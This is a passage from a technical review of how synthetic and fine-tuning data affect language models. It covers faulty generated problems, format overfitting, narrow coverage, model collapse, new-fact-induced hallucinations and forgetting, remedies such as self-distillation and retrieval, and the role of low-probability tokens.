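Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, found that difficult maths problems were useful even though many were faulty. Gemma-2-27b-it wrote new problems with intended solutions, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b tried each problem 16 times. The researchers kept problems that the smaller model solved in 10% to 90% of attempts. When they compared the intended answers with those of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found harder problems were more likely to be invalid. Yet a model trained on about 33,000 problems with an average solve rate of 20% scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, than one trained on problems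 with an average solve rate of 80%.

These results are compatible with the damage that Hosen and Singh and colleagues reported. One difference is how good the model was before training. Llama 2 7B Chat started at 23.7% on the SQL test, and its teacher scored 77.3%. Even if the smaller model had copied all the teacher's mistakes, it could still have gained more than 50 points. A model that already gives better answers than its training set contains has no such room to improve.

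Singh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The unchecked data helped the two models that started near zero and slightly hurt the two that started at 0.30 and 0.36. Four models and 139 tasks are too few to be conclusive, but all four models trained on the same data, so comparing them is more useful than comparing models from separate studies.

The kind of mistake probably matters too. A model can still learn SQL grammar and how to find the right tables from a query with one wrong condition, but it can learn little from an invented visa rule except the false rule itself.

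Havrilla and colleagues also filtered the data described as "noisy". They trained the smaller model on its own attempts that reached the intended answer, rather than on the larger model's solutions. This removed problems whose stated answer the smaller model never reached, and it kept the wording familiar to that model. Faulty problems still caused trouble before this filtering, when the researchers used the hardest problems as starting points for new ones. Invalid problems tended to produce more invalid problems, and the resulting models scored lower than those trained on variations of the original 7,500 problems.

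Checking is therefore most worthwhile when the starting model is already competent or when the answer depends on exact facts. Running a program or comparing an answer with its source gives stronger evidence than asking the generator whether it was right. The filter may remove the hard cases, so it helps to inspect what it rejects. Singh and colleagues suggest correcting faulty examples instead of discarding them, which would keep those cases in the training set. Even correct answers can do harm if they contain facts new to the model or wording to which it assigns low probability.

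### Uniform format

Generated examples often share a layout, a length and a few sentence patterns. A model can learn these regularities along with the content, then do worse on requests that call for a different form. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, call this "pattern overfitting".

They began with a 2-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch. They continued its pretraining on 300 billion tokens, 2% of which were question-answer pairs written by GPT-4, and then used SFT to turn it into a chat model. They measured knowledge, coding and maths with six benchmarks, and instruction following with FollowBench, which uses requests with several constraints. The FollowBench scores below count only answers that met every constraint.

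| Model | Six-benchmark average, before SFT | FollowBench, after SFT (%) | GSM8K maths, before SFT (%) | GSM8K maths, after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.47 | 27.58 | 15.09 | 14.33 |
| After training with synthetic pairs | 32.74 | 24.00 | 16.60 | 22.21 |
| After 300 billion more tokens of real text | 31.42 | 25.22 | 13.42 | 22.37 |
| After unlearning instead | 32.28 | 27.87 | 11.45 | 21.99 |

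Training with the synthetic pairs raised the benchmark average by 7.3 points but lowered the FollowBench score by 3.6. Words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" appeared unusually often in the pairs. After training, the model's perplexity on two other sets of instructions shifted and varied less. The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting to the pairs' format.

The experiment does not fully isolate the cause because it did not include SFT on a matching model that had continued pretraining on real text alone. The extra pretraining could therefore have caused some of the loss. However, adding more real text afterwards raised the FollowBench score slightly, which is evidence against that explanation.

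Their repair, called unlearning, lowers the model's confidence in the synthetic text while preserving its predictions on real text. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.01\sum_{\text{synthetic}}\log\left(1-p_\theta(y_i)\right)-\sum_{\text{real}}\log p_\theta(y_i)+\sum_{\text{real}}\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, and $p_{\text{old}}$ holds the model's predictions before unlearning. Before weighting, a synthetic token that the model predicts with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the first sum, while one at 0.1 adds only 0.11. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on the most predictable parts of the synthetic text. The second sum is ordinary training on real text, and the third discourages changes in the model's predictions there.

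The first sum can't fall below zero, which keeps training stable. A simpler method reverses the usual loss on the synthetic text, so the model can lower the reversed loss without limit by making the text less and less likely. When the researchers tried this, the benchmark average collapsed to 19.82.

The paper's own unlearning method used 1 billion tokens of synthetic text and restored the FollowBench score. It lowered the maths score before SFT from 16.60% to 11.45%, but almost all of that gap disappeared after SFT. These results come from a small model in pretraining, so they don't show that unlearning would repair a model after domain fine-tuning. Before training, a developer can take the simpler step of varying the format of the examples.

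In SFT, a minority of the training examples can change how a model answers in general. When Kaur and colleagues asked for one-paragraph answers in 20% of the examples drawn from older instructions, the average length of the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval fell by 38%, from 2,817 to 1,746 characters.

### Sentence structure as a false clue

A format can also become a clue to the answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 Instruct models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. For example, sentences linking places to countries took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the type of fact.

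The researchers then asked for the same facts using either the usual pattern or one that belonged to another type of fact.

| Model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another domain | Usual pattern with key words replaced by opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 13B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Changing the pattern without changing the facts roughly halved the scores. Replacing important words with their opposites had almost no effect as long as the pattern stayed the same. The models relied far more on the form of the sentence than on its meaning. The largest model was no less vulnerable than the smallest.

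This artificial training set was an extreme case, because each type of fact had only one pattern. Shaib and colleagues also found the weakness in models that had not trained on it, though its size varied a great deal. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with reworded versions of the task's usual patterns and 0.48 with patterns from other tasks. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

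The same thing could happen in domain fine-tuning if a generator always phrases billing questions one way and fault reports another. A validation set from the same generator would repeat these patterns, so its scores would not reveal the problem. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence structure within each domain. Using many templates overall is not enough if each topic still has its own.

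Structured text, such as question-answer pairs, can be useful if the examples do not all look alike. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts of original and rewritten web text. Rewriting pages as maths problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials gave average scores of 14.3 to 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best unmodified web text. They also concluded that varied output matters more than consistent formatting.

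### Narrow coverage

A generator tends to write about common cases and neglect rare ones. Part of the reason is how software samples its text. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Hosen generated data at a temperature of 0.7, as did Chan and colleagues. Suppose the next token decides whether a question is about a common fault or a rare one, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of the rare fault drops to about 0.0014, so a set of 1,000 questions would contain one or two about it instead of the expected ten.

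Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Chan and colleagues' early trials, temperatures above 0.7 lowered the quality of the data without making it more useful for training.

Instruction tuning can narrow a generator's output too. *Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to generate questions about power failures in mobile networks. One used a base model, another used an instruction-tuned model, and the third had the instruction-tuned model revise the base model's drafts. All three used passages retrieved from real troubleshooting documents.

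The researchers measured variety by converting each question into a vector and averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of questions. A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, so a lower average means more varied questions. They also filtered the question-answer pairs for relevance, support from the source documents, correct use of technical terms, and whether the documents could answer the question.

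| Generator | Average similarity | Pairs generated | Pairs that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3-14B-Base) | 0.35 | 386 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Instruction-tuned (Qwen3-8B) | 0.65 | 394 | 303 | 76.9% |
| Both combined | 0.47 | 813 | 273 | 33.6% |

The base model wrote the most varied questions, but almost none of its pairs were usable. Some of that variety may have come from poor questions, since nonsensical questions also differ from the others. The combination gave an intermediate result, but two thirds of the pairs had to be thrown away. The two models also differ in size, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference. These figures describe the training data, and a more varied set does not guarantee a better fine-tuned model.

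### New questions or more answers?

Chan and colleagues measured how coverage affects the final model. They expanded a set of 100 real questions from the SQL dataset by sampling more answers to the same questions, rewording the questions, or writing new ones. Llama 2 7B Chat, which started at 23.7%, reached the following accuracies.

| Method | 1,000 examples (%) | 10,000 examples (%) | 100,000 examples (%) |
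|---|---|---|---|
| More answers | 38.49 | 49.32 | 40.72 |
| Reworded questions | 40.33 | 54.16 | 52.42 |
| New questions | 38.10 | 65.67 | 71.18 |

With 1,000 examples, the choice of method made little difference. With 100,000, training on new questions scored 30 points higher than training on more answers to the old ones. Repeating the same questions too often eventually lowered the score, but it stayed well above the model's starting score. In this experiment, narrow coverage prevented most of the possible gain.

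New questions had less of an advantage when the researchers started with more real ones. When they started with 7,000, all three methods reached 71% to 74% with 100,000 examples.

The generator's strength also matters more for writing new questions than for rewording existing ones. In a similar experiment on school-level maths, accuracy was about 15 points lower when the weak Llama 2 7B wrote the new questions than when stronger models did. For rewording, a weak generator worked almost as well as a strong one.

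Variety may matter more for unfamiliar tests than for familiar ones. Havrilla and colleagues chose maths problems to cover as many skills as possible, and compared them with a random selection of the same size. The varied set did no better on the MATH test, which closely resembled the original problems. On the harder AIME competition, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts from 19% to 25%. The benefit became clear only when the model had at least 16 attempts, so a developer who allows one answer per question might not see it. Selecting for both difficulty and variety gave the best results overall.

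### Several generators and real text

Using several generators is another way to add variety. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct on answers to a general set of questions. They compared synthetic answers generated by a single Llama model with a set split among four models from different families.

The models trained on several sources predicted human-written answers better than those trained on one source, and their own output was less predictable. The original 8B model had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. On the fine-tuned 8B models' answers, its perplexity averaged 1.26 for models trained on one source, 1.38 for those trained on four, and 2.68 for those trained on human answers.

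However, the single source always came from the same family as the model being trained, so the benefit could come from using different families rather than from using four generators. The experiment also measures variety and the prediction of human text, so it doesn't show that several generators would improve answers in a particular field. Adding generators won't correct a factual mistake that they all make.

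Real documents can give a generator a list of topics and a source for the facts, as in Shi and colleagues' telecoms system. Real questions show how people ask for help, which documents don't. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that even 100 real questions can support a useful training set if the generator writes new ones based on them.

The other way is to train on real examples alongside synthetic ones. Ashok and May's results support keeping at least some human examples, but Murtaza and colleagues' retriever did worse with a mixture than with real data alone. A developer with some real examples should therefore compare a mixture with real data alone before adding synthetic data in bulk.

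### Model collapse is a different problem

Model collapse usually refers to a repeated process in which each new model trains on text generated by the previous one. Errors build up over the generations, and rare material disappears because each model can learn only from the previous model's output. People sometimes use the term more loosely for any harm from synthetic data.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, give a formula from earlier theoretical work on linear regression, a much simpler kind of model:

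$$E_{\text{test}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, $d$ the number of inputs, $T$ the number of training examples and $n$ the number of rounds. With 100 inputs and 1,101 examples, the error is $0.1\sigma^2$ after one round and $\sigma^2$ after ten. Other theoretical work that Zhu and colleagues cite shows that the error stays bounded if each round keeps the original real data and adds the synthetic data to it.

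Domain fine-tuning on another model's answers usually involves a single round of training, so this process can't explain the first drop in score. It becomes a concern if a developer repeatedly generates data with the latest fine-tuned model and trains on the results.

Zhu and colleagues also found that synthetic text could do harm without repeated rounds of training on model output, which they call non-iterative model collapse. They pretrained language models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text, and performance worsened as the synthetic share rose. Average perplexity on one group of 11 text collections ranged from 21 to 52 across the mixtures. The fault was narrow coverage, as the synthetic text spanned only a small part of the human text's range and overused certain phrases.

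Their remedy is to edit human text instead of generating text. Software replaces only the tokens to which a language model gives a high probability. The less predictable parts, which a generator would tend to lose, stay as people wrote them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the linear regression setting, this keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. They also report improvements in pretraining and SFT. The method needs human text, so it suits a developer with plenty of real documents or answers better than one with almost none.

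## Why can teaching new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

A true, clearly written training example can still do harm if it states a fact the model does not already know. After learning such facts, a model may give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers call these errors hallucinations because they are as fluent and specific as correct answers. Checking every training answer against its source would not prevent them.

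### Known and unknown facts

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. The test questions covered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

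To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers put each question in ten prompts, with four randomly chosen examples per prompt. For each prompt, they recorded the model's answer when it always chose the most probable next token, then sampled 16 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to place each fact in one of four categories.

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
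|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right in all ten prompts | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right in some prompts | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The Unknown label was fairly accurate, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. The other category boundaries are less reliable. When Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested an unchanged Qwen2-7B twice in *Gradual Learning*, about 5% of the facts in the bottom two categories moved up to MaybeKnown the second time.

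### Why accuracy peaks early

Gekhman and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. Test accuracy was lower when the share was larger, and longer training increased the difference. But a set with more unknown facts also had fewer known ones, so accuracy might have fallen only because the model had fewer useful examples to train on. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown facts and trained on the rest.

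The effect of unknown facts depended on when training stopped. When it stopped at the best score on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the models had learned every example, those trained with unknown facts did clearly worse.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, training had mostly improved its use of knowledge it already had. Most of what remained to learn was new, and accuracy fell as the model learned it. The researchers summarised the pattern with a fitted formula:

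$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

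Training on unknown facts alone did much more damage. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training only on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, mainly because it improved recall of other facts that the model could previously recall only some of the time.

### What happens without the unknown facts

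In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained the model on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed level and ended at 95.8%.

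This control shows that the model lost old facts only when the training set contained new ones, so neither the question format nor long training caused the fall. The same happened with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which ended at 85% to 86% accuracy with the new facts and 95% to 97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that these two models had recalled less reliably, dropping by 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown questions.

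Training only on well-known facts also did harm, though less. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to under 5%.

### Interference between similar names

The control does not show how a new fact damages an old one. Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Guessing:** training rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer even when it has no basis for doing so.
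- **Capacity:** the model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones.
- **Interference:** the model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one also changes its answer for others.

To separate them, the researchers taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while learning a million about places with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

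If capacity were the problem, both sets should have done similar damage. The researchers also varied the similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. The losses below occurred after training on 10,000 facts.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
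| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Made entirely from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory uses the key to give every answer a score, and the highest score wins. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

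$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the keys for the two places overlap. If Greece's score overtakes Italy's, the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

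When the new facts have many different answers, their effects on the old scores partly cancel out, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts disturb the old scores about ten times as much. Correct answers that score only slightly higher than the alternatives are the easiest to overturn, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

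The theory predicts which names should do more harm, but not how much harm to expect. Random identifiers still had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so the formula alone does not explain why a million of them did so little damage.

These experiments also don't fully rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing the same for real names. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the guessing explanation because the harm spread to seven kinds of facts absent from training. Interference between similar names does not easily explain why learning where towns are would affect answers about who founded a company, though both guessing and interference may contribute.

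### Attention and stored facts

Researchers also disagree about which part of the model changes. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers carry information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models of about 44 million parameters on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. The models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns barely changed, and a toy network without attention layers showed the same collapse. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers.

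In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise attention. They also used invented people, but taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them first, so that those facts counted as known. As the share of unknown facts in fine-tuning rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, and it made more mistakes. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values reduced the errors.

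That penalty does not isolate the effect of attention, because an attention layer's output also depends on the feed-forward layers below it. On a test of real-world facts, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to names fell further. Weaker attention to names therefore cannot be the whole cause of the errors, and may partly be a side effect.

Kaplan and colleagues' results fit the feed-forward explanation better. Training only the feed-forward layers produced almost the same learning and forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers preserved old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so it had few new facts to interfere with the old.

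Two of Dang and colleagues' findings matter whichever explanation is right. First, unknown facts did more harm when the training set had no known facts of the same type. For instance, a few unknown university degrees did less damage if the set also included degrees the model already knew. Second, the damage spread mainly through shared wording. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Generating questions about an entirely new product line in one fixed format would combine both problems.

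### Which remedies still let the model learn?

Kaplan and colleagues compared several methods on the same facts.

| Training method (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

The figures for new facts come from the training questions, so they show that the model could repeat the answers, but not that it could use the facts in other tasks.

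**Early stopping** ends training before the model has learned many of the new facts, so it suits a developer who wants to teach a task or an answer format. The developer also has to test old knowledge, because other scores may peak later. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on old facts peaked at 86.9% after three epochs. Answer quality peaked after four, when factual accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. Early stopping may not help if the model loses old facts first, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. The timing may have differed because their fine-tuning set contained only new people, whereas the model already knew half of Kaplan and colleagues' set.

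Freezing the feed-forward layers also protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention weight matrix.

**Self-distillation** is the only method in the table that taught the model nearly all the new facts with little loss of old ones. The researchers first trained for one epoch on known facts and saved a frozen copy of the model. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

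$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where the second term penalises the model for moving away from the copy's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike on-policy self-distillation, this method trains on the supplied answers, not on the model's own samples.

Accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak. Applying the penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. This suggests the method works by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible rival answers, such as Italy and Greece. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but slowed learning of new ones.

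The method also worked on the Alpaca data, where old facts are mixed into ordinary instructions. Factual accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak, compared with 7.4 for ordinary SFT, and answer quality was similar.

### Dropping unknown facts or rewriting answers

Dropping unknown facts from the training set is simpler than changing the training method. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it caused almost no loss of accuracy at the early stopping point and prevented most of the later decline. However, the model does not learn the dropped facts, and the developer must first test whether the starting model knows each fact.

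Li and colleagues tried to recover some of the dropped facts by training in two stages. They first trained the model on MaybeKnown facts and tested it again. In the second stage, they added any other facts it now sometimes got right, along with some well-known facts as replay. The second stage raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 33.0% to 33.8%, and Llama 3 8B's from 39.2% to 39.6%. After the first stage, 97% of the facts Qwen2 had not known were still in the bottom two categories.

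Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in the training data. When half the training questions were unknown, the model answered only 58.7% of test questions but got 61.8% of those right. Compared with ordinary training, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. This may be a good trade-off in medicine or law.

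Long answers are harder to filter because one answer may mix known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this case called Recall Rewrite. A stronger model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each one. The starting model answers each question twice. If too few of its answers support a claim, or too many contradict it, the stronger model removes the claim and rewrites the rest of the answer.

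The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 general conversations and asked it for short biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the model's claims when it was trained on the original answers, and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. But supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The average score on four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

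In this experiment, halving the share of unknown claims in the training answers made little difference. When all the checkable claims in those answers were unknown, 39.1% of the model's own claims were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 51.8% when all were known. The number of claims per training answer also varied, so the comparison is not exact.

Becker and colleagues started from base models, so a developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model should check that a method like theirs does not make the model refuse questions it could already answer.

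### When to look facts up instead

With retrieval, a model can use new facts without storing them in its weights. For each question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. When a price or regulation changes, the developer can update the document without retraining the model.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They asked three older 7-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which the models had not seen in pretraining.

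| Method | Accuracy across the three models (%) |
|---|---|
| No new information | 28–33 |
| Further pretraining on articles about the events | 32–39 |
| Retrieval | 65–75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions about the events | 81–88 |

Fine-tuning scored highest, but the test setup gave it an advantage. The researchers trained on questions written by one language model and tested on questions that another had written from the same passages. They also gave the fine-tuned models an extra output layer for choosing between the four options, so the models may have learned clues in the options as well as facts. The experiment did not measure what the models forgot. The results show that fine-tuning can work well for a fixed type of question about a fixed set of facts, but not that it is better for open questions.

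Training facts into a model can also make retrieval less effective. In *MixSD* (2026), ordinary SFT taught Qwen3-1.7B 99% of a set of invented facts. When the relevant statements were then placed in the prompt among many others, the model answered 9% of questions about those facts correctly, compared with 100% before training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B's rose from 84% to 96%. Developers who plan to combine fine-tuning with retrieval should therefore test the two together.

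Retrieval is usually better when there are many facts, when they change often, or when users need to see a source. It depends on the search finding the right passage, and it makes prompts longer. Fine-tuning can still teach the model how to use the retrieved passages and present its answers. If the model must work without access to documents, self-distillation gave the best results of the methods Kaplan and colleagues compared. Varying the wording may also help. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that models learned new facts better, and avoided catastrophic forgetting, when the training set stated each fact in many different ways.

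## Why does training on text the model finds unlikely do more damage?

A model can find text unlikely because it states a new fact, or because a person or another model worded a correct answer differently than it would. SFT pushes the model hardest to change its predictions on unlikely tokens, and several experiments link these tokens to lower scores inside and outside the domain. But the same tokens can carry the knowledge the developer wants to teach, so researchers disagree about whether training should ignore them, give them less weight or give them more.

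### How hard each token pulls

A model first gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the next token in the reference answer is $y$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v\quad\text{for every other token } v.$$

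Gradient descent raises the reference token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The gradient on the reference token's logit has a size of 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 (a loss of about 0.11) and 0.99 when it is 0.01 (a loss of about 4.61). This size can never exceed 1, so it is barely larger for a token with a probability of one in a million than for one at 0.01, although the loss is three times as large.

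A few unlikely tokens can affect an update more than many likely ones. Suppose an answer has 90 tokens with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.01. If each token's pull on the update is one minus its probability, the 90 likely tokens have a combined pull of 9, and the ten unlikely ones 9.9.

This calculation shows where the training signal is strongest, but it doesn't prove that unlikely tokens cause forgetting. It concerns the logits for one prompt, whereas training changes weights that all prompts share. Other abilities suffer only if they depend on those weights in a similar way, as Kaplan and colleagues found with similar place names. A strong signal towards a rare technical term might therefore affect nothing else. Common training software also rescales each weight's updates, so a signal ten times stronger doesn't necessarily change the weights ten times as much.

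### Human, rephrased and self-generated answers

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, tested the link by training models on different answers to the same kinds of question. They used LoRA and two datasets with human-written solutions, the competition problems in MATH and the short Python tasks in MBPP. They also had each model produce two other sets of answers:

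- **Self-generated answers:** the model tried each question 32 times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers kept correct attempts and trained on the one with the lowest perplexity.
- **Rephrased answers:** the model saw the question and the human answer, and rewrote the answer in its own words. Yang, Liu and colleagues had proposed this method in 2024.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The "other tests" are GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science questions), BIRD (database queries) and whichever of MATH and MBPP the model did not train on. The last row uses a masking method described below.

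| Training answers | Perplexity, MATH | MATH score (%) | Other tests (%) | Perplexity, MBPP | MBPP score (%) | Other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 31.4 | 57.6 | – | 59.3 | 50.7 |
| Human-written | 2.45 | 25.8 | 48.7 | 4.83 | 57.9 | 29.6 |
| Rephrased | 2.11 | 32.9 | 59.1 | 1.69 | 54.1 | 49.2 |
| Self-generated | 1.34 | 34.4 | 59.5 | 1.16 | 61.6 | 52.7 |
| Human-written, masked | – | 33.4 | 58.0 | – | 61.1 | 51.8 |

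Training on human answers to MATH lowered the model's MATH score by 5.6 points, or 17.8% in relative terms, while training on self-generated answers raised it by 3 points, or 9.6%. The human answers to MBPP had the highest perplexity, and training on them lowered the average score on other tests the most, by 21 points.

Some of that damage may only be a change in answer format. After training on only 374 Python problems, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. Mistral 7B Instruct scored zero on GSM8K after training on the human MATH answers. The scoring program looked for a number after a specific marker, so a model that stopped using the marker could score zero even if its arithmetic was right.

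These results help explain why some synthetic data are safer than human data. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it already finds likely, so training on them changes its weights only slightly. The model can still learn from them, because the filter keeps only correct attempts and training makes those more likely. Correct human solutions may contain tokens the model finds unlikely, because they skip steps, use unfamiliar notation or take an approach the model would not have chosen. Answers from a very different model can have the same drawback.

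Wu and colleagues also separated the effect of familiar wording from that of correctness by training Llama on self-generated MBPP answers that were all correct, 75% correct or all wrong. Its MBPP scores were 60.6%, 59.3% and 56.1%, compared with 59.3% before training. On GSM8K, all three versions scored about 77%, well above the version trained on correct human answers. Training on wrong answers in the model's own words therefore lowered the target score but did little harm elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, correctness made almost no difference even to the target score.

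The self-generated sets had a hidden advantage because they left out every question the model never solved. For Llama, only 213 of the 374 MBPP problems remained, and these were probably easier.

### Why rephrasing sometimes failed

Rephrased answers usually protected other abilities better than human answers did, but they were less reliable on the target task. Llama's MBPP score fell by 5.2 points, more than with human answers. Gemma 2 2B's MATH score fell from 28.1% to 20.0%, slightly below the 21.7% it scored with human answers.

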